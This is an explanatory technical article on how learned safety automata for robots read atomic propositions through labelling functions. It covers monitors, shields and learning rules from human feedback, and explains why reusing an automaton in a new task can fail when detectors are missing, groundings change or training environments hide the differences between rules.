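# Atomic propositions and labelling functions in the reuse of learned safety automata

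## Learned safety automata and the symbols they read

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that follows the behaviour of a robot or program step by step and enters a permanent "violation" state as soon as that behaviour breaks a rule. Engineers use them in formal verification, robotics and reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Usually somebody writes the rule by hand. For a *learned* safety automaton, a person instead judges whether each example of behaviour is acceptable, and an algorithm searches for a small machine that agrees with those judgements.

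The automaton reads only a handful of symbols, such as "near human" or "holding a knife", which separate software computes from raw data such as camera images and joint angles. This separation is why researchers hope to reuse a rule learned in one task in another. It also causes most of the difficulty, because the automaton can carry over to a new task only if its symbols do too.

### From raw states to labels

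An *atomic proposition* is a statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "near human", and is the smallest unit a rule can mention. The finite set of propositions available to an automaton is its *vocabulary*, or AP. The *label* of a moment is the set of propositions in AP that are true then. A vocabulary of n propositions has 2^n possible labels, including the empty one, so three propositions give eight.

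The *labelling function*, usually written L: S → 2^AP, maps each raw state to the set of propositions that count as true in it. Here S is the set of raw states and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of the vocabulary AP. The part of L that decides one proposition is a *detector*, which may be a one-line test (is the nearest person less than a metre away?) or a trained image classifier. A symbol's *grounding* is its link to the raw states in which it counts as true. Two robots can share the symbol "near human" and ground it differently.

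L turns the sequence of states a robot passes through into a *label trace*. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an underwater vehicle with the vocabulary shipwreck, fish and coral-reefs. If the vehicle spends three steps over open sea floor and then reaches a reef, the trace is ∅, ∅, ∅, {coral-reefs}. The trace doesn't record the vehicle's coordinates or the position of the fish, so the labels must capture everything the rule depends on.

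Some papers, such as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), label transitions instead of states, so L also takes the action and the next state as input. This suits propositions that describe events, like picking something up.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the standard definition of a safety property, in which every trace that violates the property has a finite *bad prefix*, a beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. "Never touch the reef" is a safety property, but "keep returning to the charger for ever" is not, because however long a robot has stayed away, it could still go back. When the bad prefixes form a regular language (roughly, one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise), some deterministic automaton recognises exactly those prefixes. The automaton reads one label per step and consists of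 a finite set of states Q, a start state, a transition function δ: Q × 2^AP → Q that gives the next state for each current state and label, and a set of states that count as violations.

### The knife automaton

The example from here on is a household robot that handles knives. It must not come near a person while it has a knife out. The vocabulary has three propositions: *pick* (the robot picks up a knife in this step), *stow* (it puts the knife away in this step) and *near* (a person is close by). The automaton starts in state q0 ("knife away"). Its other states are q1 ("knife out") and the violation state.

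| Label | Next state from q0 | Next state from q1 |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | q0 | q1 |
| {pick} | q1 | q1 |
| {stow} | q0 | q0 |
| {near} | q0 | violation |
| {pick, stow} | q1 | q1 |
| {pick, near} | violation | violation |
| {stow, near} | q0 | violation |
| {pick, stow, near} | violation | violation |

No label leads out of the violation state. A label is a set, so it does not record the order of events within a step. If pick and near hold in the same step, for example, the person may or may not have stepped back before the robot took the knife. The table therefore takes the cautious reading of every label with several propositions. A knife that was out at any point in the step counts as out for the whole step, and if pick and stow coincide, the automaton treats the knife as still out afterwards. A less cautious designer might let {stow, near} lead from q1 back to q0.

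The state q1 is memory. Compare the trace {near} with the trace {pick}, {near}. The last label is the same in both, yet only the longer trace breaks the rule, so no test of the current label alone can get both right. The automaton has to keep one bit about the past. Now give the robot a different vocabulary: near, and *hold*, which is true whenever a knife is in the robot's hand at some point in the step. The rule becomes "never hold and near together", or G ¬(hold ∧ near) in temporal logic, where G means "at every step". The current label is now enough to detect a breach, and q0 and q1 collapse into a single state. (The two versions can part ways after a step with both pick and stow, where the three-proposition automaton has to guess where the knife ended up and the hold detector does not.)

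The vocabulary therefore determines how much memory the automaton needs. The same trade-off applies to *reward machines*, finite-state machines that read the same kind of labels but output rewards instead of verdicts. Most experiments on labelling use reward machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one.

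A hold detector, though, must recognise a knife in the gripper from the present state, whereas pick and stow might come straight from the robot's command log. A vocabulary containing only near would not work, because the traces {pick}, {near} and ∅, {near} need different verdicts but would both become ∅, {near}, and no automaton of any size can give one trace two verdicts. Similarly, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* explicitly requires a reward machine's labelling function to preserve enough of the history for the trace to determine the reward and the end of the episode.

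### Monitors and shields

The simplest way to use the automaton at run time is as a *monitor*. At each step, the software computes the label, looks up the next automaton state, and raises an alarm or stops the robot if that state is the violation state. A monitor does not require a model of how the world behaves, but it reacts too late to prevent a violation. When the knife automaton reaches its violation state, the robot is already holding an exposed blade next to someone.

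A *shield* acts earlier, by filtering actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning in two forms. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose, then replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

The automaton alone is not enough to determine which actions are safe, because this requires looking ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues combine it with a coarse model of the environment and solve a game on the combination. The environment picks the next label, the system picks the next action, and the system wins if it never reaches a violation. An action is safe if the system can still win after taking it, whatever the environment does. Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with a valve that must keep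 each setting for at least three seconds. The automaton distinguishes only three water levels (below 1, from 1 to 99, above 99). The combined game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above a level of 93, since the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds while up to two litres a second flowed in.

The automaton in such a shield can be reused in a new task, but the shield has to be recomputed even if the rule stays the same, because the model of the environment generally doesn't carry over. The rule is independent of the agent's learning objective, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out, and this favours reuse.

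The guarantee also applies only to what the labels record. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the sequence of labels and actions stays within what the automaton allows, as long as the model of the environment is right. If the near detector fails to register children, the proof still holds even though a child is at risk.

The robot also needs the automaton state to plan. Whether it may enter an occupied corridor depends on whether the automaton is in q0 or q1, and the corridor looks the same in both cases. Goodall and Belardinelli note that for rules beyond simple invariants, a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) based only on the current environment state may miss the required safety level or perform worse than it could. They therefore give the policy the pair (s, q), which combines the environment state with the automaton state.

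### Learning the rule from a person

The basic request in this kind of learning is the *membership query*, in which the algorithm presents one execution and a person judges it acceptable or unacceptable. Classical algorithms also use equivalence queries, in which the person must judge whether a whole hypothesis is correct and give a counterexample if it isn't. Few people could do that for a transition table. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do not use equivalence queries. Their teacher only labels traces and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Their method produces a formula of linear temporal logic on finite traces, which standard tools translate into an automaton.

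The method works by elimination. In the experiments, the teacher first labels ten traces. The program generates the formulas up to a given size (as many as 5.1 million), keeps those that agree with the labels so far, and adopts a smallest one as its hypothesis. It then picks another of the remaining formulas, constructs a trace on which the two disagree, and asks the teacher to label it. Either label eliminates one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the program discards the second one without asking the teacher.

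In Roy and Huang's worked example, a service robot has the vocabulary pickup and deliver, and the rule is that a delivery must follow every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The teacher rejects an opening trace that consists of the single label {pickup, deliver}, which settles the case where both happen at once. In the knife table, that kind of case had to be settled by stipulation. The program finds the rule after 16 queries with a hint from the teacher, and after 20 without.

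They then ran the method on 36 target formulas, 20 over abstract letters with any trace allowed and 16 in small simulated environments (an office grid, a taxi problem and two mazes with a key and a door). When the program compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found the target in every run. It used an average of 16.2 labelled traces where any trace was allowed and 12.5 in the environments, including the initial ten. In the environments, "found" means correct on the traces that can occur there, so the rule may be wrong when reused elsewhere.

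A person could plausibly answer that many questions in one sitting. But the teacher in these runs was a program that evaluated the true formula and made no mistakes. The size limit on the search was also always one above the true size, which nobody would know in practice. Many of the targets are goals ("eventually reach the office") rather than safety rules. Correct hints reduced the number of queries by up to 16%, but using incorrect hints to narrow the search cut the success rate to between 54% and 74%. Roy and Huang leave human users and noisy labels to future work.

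Real teachers may well do worse. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, cite studies in which people were rather bad at answering membership queries. They also use *preference queries*, where the person ranks two executions. Their robot must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and if it has stepped in water, it must visit a dryer before it recharges. The automaton for the water rule has much the same structure as the knife automaton, with "wet" in place of "knife out".

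*Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) learns a safety constraint and a policy together. It alternates between training the policy under the current estimate of the constraint and revising that estimate. The method has a human expert label trajectories from the policy as safe or unsafe, and an evolutionary algorithm then revises the constraint to fit the labels. In the experiments, a program replaced the expert and computed the labels from the true constraint. The share of unsafe trajectories fell from 73.2% to 1.2% on a 6×6 grid and from 91.4% to 11.1% on a 10×10 grid.

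In a sequel, *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) automated the labelling in the same way. They also supplied the form of the constraint in advance and learned only its parameters, which in one task are the coordinates of eight hazards (16 values). Such a rule applies to only one room, because it contains coordinates rather than a symbol such as "near hazard" that could be grounded again in another room.

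All these methods start from a predefined vocabulary. Roy and Huang search among formulas over a finite set AP, and Shah and colleagues work with a given alphabet of tile colours. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that work on reward machines often takes both the propositions and the labelling function as given. This holds even when the vocabulary is large. In *CEDAR*, Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) have a language model choose the symbols for a Minecraft agent's rules from an inventory of 1,429. Each of these symbols already has an implementation, and the system cannot express a rule that needs any other.

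Nobody asks the teacher whether the vocabulary is adequate, either. Roy and Huang's five types of question cover whether something happens that should not, whether something required is missing, whether events come in the wrong order, whether a task is unfinished, and whether something happens too often or not often enough. Suppose the person training the knife robot does not mind a knife in its sheath. None of the five types prompts the teacher for a new proposition. A free-text answer could mention the sheath, but it must then be translated into a formula over the existing propositions, none of which represents the sheath. The teacher can then only accept some executions and reject others that have identical symbols.

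### Why reuse the automaton, and what gets in the way

Collecting human verdicts takes a lot of work, and nobody wants to repeat it for every new task. Watanabe and colleagues point out that methods which learn a reward or a policy typically produce a function that is specific to the robot and environment of the training data and fragile when either changes. The knife automaton has no reference to motors, a floor plan or a goal, so in principle the same three-state automaton can supervise a robot that cooks and a robot that lays the table. Shah and colleagues count easy transfer across environments among the benefits of formal specifications, although their experiments examine how many membership queries the preferences can replace.

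There is some evidence that a separately learned rule still holds when combined with a skill. Chen and colleagues learn "sleep at night" as a separate automaton and intersect it with one for mining diamonds, so that the combined controller accepts only traces that both accept. In all five trials, the agent found a diamond and kept the rule. Two agents that wrote program code, each tried with and without added run-time checks, never did both in the same trial, though they had the same instruction and access to the same game data. Five trials is a small sample. A more important limitation is that the rule and the skill took their symbols from one simulator, with one implementation of each symbol. The experiment therefore supports combining automata over shared symbols but leaves open what happens when the symbols have to be computed anew.

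Suppose we move the knife automaton to a second robot in another kitchen. The new robot may have no way to tell that it has picked up a knife, which is a case of a *missing detector*. If the software treats pick as false at every step, the automaton stays in q0 and never reports a violation, whatever the robot does with the knife. A missing stow detector causes false alarms instead. After the first pick, the automaton never returns to q0, so it counts the next approach to a person as a violation even if the knife has been in its drawer for an hour. The owner would soon notice these false alarms, but could more easily overlook the violations that go unreported when the pick detector is missing.

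Or all the detectors are there, but one of them computes something else. On the old robot near meant "within one metre of the base", and on the new one it means "a person appears in the camera image". This is a *changed grounding*, and it can happen without any change to the code: if the new robot's arm is twice as long, one metre no longer marks the same danger. (Plain detector noise, where the meaning is right and the answer is sometimes wrong, is a separate problem.)

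The new kitchen may also contain a danger that no symbol in the vocabulary describes, which is a *missing symbol*. Suppose the second robot also carries pans of hot oil. Every detector works and every symbol means what it used to mean. When the robot tips oil over somebody's hand, the automaton stays in q0, because all that pick, stow and near can capture of the accident is that a person was close by.

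## What must hold for the automaton's verdicts to carry over to a new task

The robot in the second kitchen probably doesn't use the labels pick, stow and near. Suppose its software reports *grasp* (the gripper closes on an object in this step), *release* (the gripper puts an object back in its place in this step), *blade* (that object has a blade) and *person* (somebody is close by). Before anyone can reuse the knife automaton, an engineer has to translate the new labels into the old ones. The natural choice is to read grasp together with blade as pick, release together with blade as stow, and person as near.

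### Translating the labels

Let Σ be the old alphabet, meaning the set of all labels the automaton can read, and Σ' the new one. Here Σ has 8 labels and Σ' has 16. The translation is a function h: Σ' → Σ. It sends {grasp, blade, person} to {pick, near}, for example, and {grasp, person}, where the robot has taken a spoon, to {near}. The reused automaton keeps the old states, start state and violation state, and moves by the rule

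δ'(q, σ') = δ(q, h(σ')).

This always gives a complete deterministic automaton, because h maps each new label to exactly one old label and δ then gives exactly one next state. By induction on the length of the trace, the new automaton reaches the same state on σ'₁ … σ'ₙ as the old one reaches on h(σ'₁) … h(σ'ₙ). It therefore rejects exactly the new traces whose translations the old automaton rejects. This property is known as the closure of regular languages under inverse homomorphism. The new alphabet can be infinite. In an example from *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015), the same automaton reads real numbers between 0 and 100 once its symbols stand for sets of such numbers.

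The closure theorem guarantees that the new automaton applies the old rule to the translated trace, but not that the translation h is correct, so the verdicts can still be wrong. The automaton is well-formed even if h swaps pick and stow, or if h maps every label to ∅, in which case it never reports a violation.

The function h is also limited in what it can express, because it uses only one label at a time. Suppose the new robot reports only *in-hand*, which is true if the gripper holds a knife at the end of the step. Then *pick* means "*in-hand* now but not one step ago". No function of the current label can compute that, so the translation needs its own memory of the previous step.

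Researchers who learn automata from running software call a translator with memory a *mapper*. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, define it as a component with its own states, a rule for updating them, and a function that turns each concrete symbol into an abstract one depending on the current state. In their running example, the mapper stores the name and password that a user registers, and reduces every later login attempt to "correct login" or "wrong login". The learner then works with a few symbols instead of infinitely many. The knife robot's mapper needs to store one bit, the previous value of in-hand. Combined with the three-state automaton, it gives a machine with at most six states, but it would miss a knife that the robot takes and returns within a single step.

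One old symbol may also correspond to several new steps, such as reaching, closing the gripper and lifting. Vaandrager and Wißmann (2023) study this case in *Action Codes*, where each abstract action stands for a sequence of concrete ones. The length of a step can also matter. The knife automaton's verdicts don't depend on how often a label repeats, but an automaton that enforces the water tank's three-second rule by counting one-second steps would treat the three seconds as over after 0.3 seconds on a controller that runs ten times as fast.

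### Three conditions for correct verdicts

Let τ be a trajectory of the new robot and V(τ) the verdict that the person who trained the automaton would give on it. Let M(τ) be the label trace that the old symbols, understood as intended, assign to τ. Write L' for the new labelling function and A for the old automaton's verdict on a trace. The reused automaton is correct if V(τ) = A(h(L'(τ))) for every trajectory that can occur in the new task. This follows from three conditions:

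1. The person's verdict depends on a trajectory only through its label trace. In symbols, V(τ) = J(M(τ)) for some function J, and J is the same in both tasks.
2. The new detectors, after translation, pick out what the old ones meant: h(L'(τ)) = M(τ).
3. The original feedback settled the label traces of the new task, so that A agrees with J on all of them.

Together, the conditions give V(τ) = J(M(τ)) = J(h(L'(τ))) = A(h(L'(τ))), where each equality follows from one condition. They are sufficient but not necessary, since two errors can cancel out.

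Whether the labels are enough for the person's judgement depends on the task as well as the vocabulary. Suppose the old kitchen had only chef's knives, so the label "knife out" captured everything relevant. The new kitchen also has butter knives, and the same person is happy for the robot to walk past with one. A trajectory with a chef's knife and one with a butter knife now share the label trace {pick}, {near} but deserve different verdicts, although neither the robot's software nor the person's opinions have changed.

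A finite machine must also be able to compute J. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains that reward machines can distinguish histories only by means of finitely many regular expressions, so they cannot, for instance, keep an unbounded count of how often the agent has reached some state.

Work on mappers describes how insufficient labels show up in practice. If a mapper merges too much, a deterministic system seems to respond differently to the same abstract input. LearnLib, the learning tool Aarts and colleagues used, crashes when this happens, and in earlier case studies the researchers refined the mapper by hand until the contradictions stopped. Their program Tomte automates this refinement for systems that can only test data values for equality. With insufficient labels, a person who judges trajectories would likewise seem to contradict themselves, accepting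 {pick}, {near} once and rejecting it later.

Conflicting verdicts on the same label trace can appear only if someone presents that trace more than once. Roy and Huang's learner never repeats a trace after its opening sample, because it asks only about traces on which two surviving formulas disagree, and all surviving formulas agree on the traces that already have a verdict. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager also warn, in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata*, that if a mapper always chooses the same concrete action for a given abstract one, testing may reveal no problem even though the learned model is wrong. For example, if every query about "pick" comes with a video of a chef's knife, the learner gets no verdict on picking up a butter knife.

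Let H be a machine learned through a mapper. It is a theorem that if H allows everything the system does *as seen through the mapper*, then H, translated back through the same mapper, allows everything the real system does. In general the translated machine also allows things the real system doesn't do, but it is exact if H is deterministic and the mapper never merges two different outputs. Here the outputs are the person's verdicts, which the mapper can keep distinct by passing them on unchanged. The theorem's premise is harder to establish. New detectors amount to a new mapper, so even if the premise was checked with the old labels, someone has to establish again that the person, seen through the new labels, behaves as H predicts.

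The old labelling function L is defined on the old robot's raw states. The new robot has different cameras and joints, so its raw states are different and L does not apply to them. L alone therefore does not determine whether the new robot's detector for "near" should preserve the old measurement or the danger that measurement stood for.

The detectors needn't be right all the time, because an error matters only if it changes the automaton's path. In state q0, the labels ∅, {stow} and {near} all lead back to q0, so while the knife is away, an error in the near detector has no effect unless the robot is picking up a knife in that step. This tolerance is specific to the knife rule, and the same detectors might be too inaccurate for another rule over the same symbols.

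### Traces that the first kitchen never allowed

Feedback can determine a rule only on traces that could occur in the environment where the person gave it. Let L(E) be the set of label traces feasible in an environment E. Roy and Huang define two formulas as *equivalent relative to E* if no trace in L(E) satisfies one and violates the other. They prove that their learner ends with a formula equivalent to the true rule relative to E if it compares its hypothesis with every rival and some formula in its search range expresses the true rule. No learner confined to E could do better, because a query that separates the two formulas would have to show the teacher a trace that cannot occur in E.

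In the taxi simulation, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and after that deliver them" are different formulas, but they agree on every feasible trace because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. If the passenger is already in the taxi at the start of a new task, the taxi can deliver them without a pickup, which satisfies only the first formula.

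In the experiments with simulated environments, the learner discarded about 310 rival automata per run because no feasible trace separated them from the hypothesis, compared with about 14 per run when it could query any trace. Some of the 310 are equivalent to the hypothesis, but many would presumably behave differently in another environment.

A locked door can hide the difference between the knife rule and a simpler rule. Suppose the first kitchen is so small that anybody in the room counts as near. For safety, its door locks when a knife leaves the block and unlocks in the step after the knife is back. If nobody is near when the robot takes the knife, nobody can come near until it has put the knife away. In this kitchen, the full knife rule therefore agrees with the much simpler G ¬(pick ∧ near), "never pick up a knife while somebody is near", on every trace that can occur.

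Roy and Huang's learner would settle on the simple rule or something equally short. It generates formulas in order of size, which is the number of nodes in the syntax tree, with a negated proposition counting as one node. The simple rule, written as G(¬pick ∨ ¬near), has four nodes. The full rule depends on all three propositions, and any such formula has at least five nodes, three for the propositions and two for the operators that join them. So before the learner generates the full rule, it has already found a formula that is correct for everything that can happen in the room, and no later query can rule that formula out.

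Then the owner moves to a house with an open-plan kitchen, where the trace {pick}, {near} is possible. The detectors work, the symbols have kept their meanings, and the person's verdict depends only on the labels. The reused automaton still lets the robot approach a guest while holding a knife, because learning never added the state q1, which records that a knife is out.

No amount of testing in the first kitchen would have caught this. Even when a mistake could show up in the training environment, random testing can easily miss it. Roy and Huang tested the formulas from a faster version of their learner, which compares its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and sometimes stops too early. In the environments, 60 random test runs exposed 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21.

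With models of both environments, an engineer could check whether every label trace of the new task, after translation, was already feasible in the old one. If so, Roy and Huang's theorem covers the new task too. If not, the program could search the new environment for a trace on which the learned rule and a rival rule disagree, and ask the person about it. This would require keeping the rivals, which the current program discards as soon as it finds them equivalent. Alternatively, the program could ask about arbitrary traces from the start. That takes only a few more queries, but the person then has to judge executions that are impossible in the first kitchen and so can't be filmed there.

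### Missing detectors

Suppose the rule is correct but the new robot has no detector for one of the rule's three propositions. If the software leaves that proposition out of every label, the automaton reads it as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) points out that standard monitoring depends on this convention and so cannot tell "false" from "unknown".

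They illustrate the consequences with a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The rover passes a barrel with a cut in it, meets gamma radiation at the first two barrels, and correctly turns back to base. The monitor receives no information about the cut or the radiation. It therefore gives a false reassurance that the rover has moved on from an undamaged barrel, and a false alarm that the rover has aborted its mission without any gamma radiation to justify this.

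The knife automaton can also raise false alarms or miss violations, depending on which detector is missing. Without a detector for stow, it raises false alarms, and a shield built on it would keep the robot away from people permanently after the first pick. Without a detector for pick, it never reports a violation. The same is true without a detector for near. The automaton still moves correctly between q0 and q1, but it cannot reach the violation state because every label that leads there contains near.

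The more careful approach is to treat the missing value as unknown. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the standard construction. The monitor keeps a *belief set* B of all the states that the automaton could be in, given what the monitor has seen. When it observes a partial label o, it considers every full label σ that agrees with o on the observable propositions AP_obs, and updates the set:

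B' = { δ(q, σ) : q ∈ B and σ ∩ AP_obs = o }.

Let B be the set of states the automaton could be in. If B doesn't contain the violation state, the robot has kept the rule so far. If B contains only the violation state, the robot has broken the rule. Otherwise, the monitor can't determine which is true. Tracking B takes little computation for a three-state automaton, because B can only be one of seven non-empty sets.

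The robot without a near detector starts with B = {q0}. When it picks up a knife, the true label is either {pick} or {pick, near}, so B becomes {q1, violation}. Putting the knife away changes B to {q0, violation}. Nothing leads out of the violation state, so a violation can never be ruled out. It can never be confirmed either, because it is always possible that nobody was there. In Bollig's terms, every prefix of the trace is *ugly*, meaning that no continuation can settle the verdict. With all three detectors, some continuation can always settle it, as for every safety property under full observation.

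Losing stow does less damage. After {pick}, B contains only q1. If somebody is near in the very next step, the violation is certain, because the knife table counts a knife put away during a step as out for the whole step. B grows to {q0, q1} only after a step without a pick, and from then on an approach is a possible violation rather than a certain one. The next pick reduces B to {q1} again.

| Missing detector | Missing value read as false | Earliest possible violation, value unknown | Can a violation become certain? |
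|---|---|---|---|
| stow | alarm as soon as somebody is near during or after the first pick | the same moment | yes |
| near | never an alarm | the first pick | no |
| pick | never an alarm | the first time somebody is near | no |

Firm verdicts are safe to act on. Ferrando and Malvone prove, for their own version of this idea, that any firm verdict a monitor reaches with incomplete information is the one it would have reached with complete information. Someone must still decide what the robot does when the monitor reaches no firm verdict.

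If the robot stops only when it is certain of a violation, then without a detector for either near or pick it will never stop, and it will give no sign that anything is wrong. If it avoids every possible violation, it becomes close to useless. Without near it can't be allowed to pick up a knife at all, and without pick it can't be allowed to go near anyone. Better software can't solve this problem, because a robot without a near detector can't distinguish picking up a knife with nobody around from picking one up next to someone. The two cases need different verdicts, so any fixed response to that observation is wrong in one of them.

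Reading the missing value as false makes the decision implicitly. For stow it has the same effect as avoiding every possible violation, and for near and pick the same effect as waiting for certainty. An engineer who wants caution throughout could set a missing near or pick permanently to true and a missing stow to false. That works because each proposition, when true, can only move the knife automaton toward a violation or only away from one. If a rule requires an open door in one state and a closed door in another, neither constant is cautious in both states, but the belief set still is.

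Many gaps are only partial. A pressure sensor, for example, may show that the gripper has closed on something without showing what it is. Ferrando and Malvone's monitor handles this kind of confusion, such as a camera that can't distinguish a cut from a rust stain. With such a monitor, the knife robot would have to treat every grasp as a possible pick, so after lifting a spoon it would have to keep its distance as if it were holding a knife.

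Knowledge about the task can recover some of the lost verdicts. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, monitor a rule that the sum of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing, but the monitor may assume that it was between 1 and 5. The next three readings are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that tracks only ranges places the final sum between 12 and 20, so it can't reach a verdict. Their monitor keeps the unknown reading as a symbol, which cancels out when that reading drops from the sum. The result is exactly 16, which violates the rule. Experiments in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) also illustrate how assumptions can lead to earlier verdicts and make it possible to monitor rules about events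 that the monitor can't observe.

Two modest assumptions would help the robot without a pick detector: it only puts away knives it has already picked up, and it never picks up and puts away a knife in the same step. If it then observes {near} followed directly by {stow}, the knife must already have been out while the person was near, so the violation is certain, though detected one step late. If a step with an empty label comes between the two, the robot may have picked up the knife after the person left, so it remains uncertain whether a violation occurred.

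An engineer who has a finite model of the new task can check in advance what such reasoning can detect. Bollig shows that one can decide in polynomial time whether an observer will always recognise a hidden fault within a given number of steps. The observer can miss this deadline exactly when some faulty run still looks like a fault-free one that many steps after the fault. Late recognition is useful for a monitor that keeps records or alerts the owner, but a shield needs this information before the robot moves.

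The assumptions also have to be true in the new kitchen. If people there sometimes put a knife straight into the gripper, the robot will put away knives it never picked up, and the monitor will report a definite violation when there may not have been one.

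## First view: build detectors for the same symbols in each new task

The most direct remedy for a missing or changed detector is to build a correct one. On this view, the knife automaton and its three symbols stay the same, and whoever sets up the second robot writes or trains new detectors for pick, stow and near.

### The case for a fixed vocabulary

One attraction is that people can still read the rule. An engineer can read all 16 entries in the knife table in a few minutes without knowing anything about the robot's cameras. People can also catch mistakes by reading it. Watanabe and colleagues have a bartending robot that must not pour a third liquor, o2, before the other two. They write this rule as G(o2 → X(¬o0 ∧ ¬o1)), where X means "at the next step". This formula only forbids pouring o0 or o1 in the step right after o2, so a robot that starts with o2, waits one step and then pours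 the other two satisfies it. Their robot still poured in the right order, presumably because it also had demonstrations to follow. The same mistake would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

An engineer can also test the detectors one at a time. Testing near requires a set of situations in which someone has recorded whether a person was close by. Whoever records this can ignore knives and the order of events, and judging whether anyone is close by is easier than judging whether a whole execution was acceptable. If the robot later carries a blade up to a guest, the log of labels helps to locate the fault. If near is missing from the log, the detector failed. If the labels are right and the automaton still reported no violation, the problem is in the rule or the vocabulary.

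Finally, the robot-specific work stays in the detectors. Suppose a manufacturer has 5 robot models, 20 rules and a vocabulary of 10 propositions. It needs 10 detectors for each model, or 50 in total, and 20 automata that all the models share. Learning every rule directly from each robot's raw states would take 100 rounds of human feedback. Errors in the *near* detector affect every rule that mentions *near*, so fixing them improves all of those rules.

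### Learned automata on new maps

Watanabe and colleagues test this kind of reuse on simulated robots. Their method mainly learns the task, such as visiting a shipwreck and a school of fish. They write the safety rule by hand as a formula and give it to the learner. Each demonstration is already a sequence of labels, so the learner has no access to coordinates or images.

The result is a *probabilistic automaton*, a deterministic automaton with a probability on each transition and a probability of stopping in each state. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the automaton accepts every trace whose probability is above zero. More probable traces count as preferred, on the assumption that people demonstrate their favourite way of doing a task more often. Learning has three steps:

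1. The program arranges the demonstrations in a tree, in which traces with the same beginning share a branch, and records how many demonstrations pass through each node.
2. It looks for pairs of nodes that it can merge, along with everything below them. In the variant used here, it merges two nodes tentatively and keeps the merge if a score for the whole automaton improves.
3. It turns the counts on the transitions out of each state into probabilities.

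A parameter α controls how readily the program merges, and too much merging destroys memory. One task closely resembles Shah and colleagues' example of a robot that must dry off before it recharges, except that here the robot dries off on a carpet. From five demonstrations, the program learned the drying rule with α = 0.4, but with α = 4 it produced a two-state automaton that lets the robot charge while wet.

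The safety formula prevents such merges. Watanabe and colleagues translate it into a safety automaton, run every demonstration through that automaton, and tag each node of the tree with the state reached there. The program may then merge two nodes only if they have the same tag. As long as no demonstration breaks the safety rule, every path through the learned automaton corresponds to a path through the safety automaton, so no accepted trace breaks the rule, whatever the value of α. With tags and α = 4, the same five demonstrations gave a five-state automaton that satisfies the drying rule. Learning without tags and then intersecting the result with the safety automaton is just as safe, but it gave 13 states and a larger average error in the probabilities (1.65 × 10⁻³, against 7.42 × 10⁻⁵).

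To use the automaton somewhere new, the planner needs a model of that place, including a labelling function L. The planner pairs each model state with an automaton state q, and when the robot moves to s′ it updates q to δ(q, L(s′)). In the 2021 conference paper by Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints*, only the robot moves, and the planner searches the combined graph for the most probable accepted trace. The later extended version treats the surroundings as an opponent. Its planner computes strategies that complete the task whatever the opponent does within the limits of the model, with different trade-offs between the demonstrator's preferences and the robot's costs.

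In every new setting, the researchers supplied the labels themselves, as part of the model:

| New setting | What changed | Labels supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sea floor, fish moved | the fish are now on the way to the wreck | shipwreck, fish and coral-reefs, from the map |
| Charging grid, new layouts | positions of the coloured tiles | lava, water, carpet and charging station, from the robot's tile |
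| Charging grid, different robot | the robot can only move diagonally | the same tile labels |
| Sea floor, moving fish | the fish swim freely, and another vehicle is in the way | fish is true when robot and fish share a cell; the rest from the map |
| Charging grid, pedestrian | a pedestrian walks in the top two rows | the same tile labels |

The planner found correct plans in all of these settings. When the fish moved at random, the robot completed the task in all 1,000 simulated runs. The automaton for that task has only four states, but the combined game has 15,626, and computing the strategies took about 20 minutes on a laptop. Watanabe and colleagues also had a robot arm build an arch and mix a cocktail. These two tasks don't test reuse, because each had its own automaton, learned from nine demonstrations for the arch and three for the cocktail.

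The preferences transfer less well than the rule. In the original sea-floor automaton, every step over open floor multiplies the probability of a trace by 0.5, and going to the wreck first is four times as probable as going to the fish first (0.4 against 0.1). The preference is therefore cancelled if going to the wreck first takes two extra steps. If a new map divides the same sea floor into cells half as wide, a detour takes twice as many steps, and the planner will more often visit the fish first even though the demonstrator's wishes haven't changed.

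The learned automaton also rejects any label that never occurred at the corresponding point in the demonstrations. The sea-floor automaton has transitions for ∅, {shipwreck} and {fish}, but none for {shipwreck, fish}. If the fish swim into the wreck and a robot visits them there, the automaton rejects its trace, although the robot has done nothing wrong. This error is a cautious one, and the knife automaton avoids it by having an entry for every label. But even with perfect detectors, a new environment can cause this error by combining familiar symbols in unfamiliar ways.

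### Transferring experience through a shared automaton

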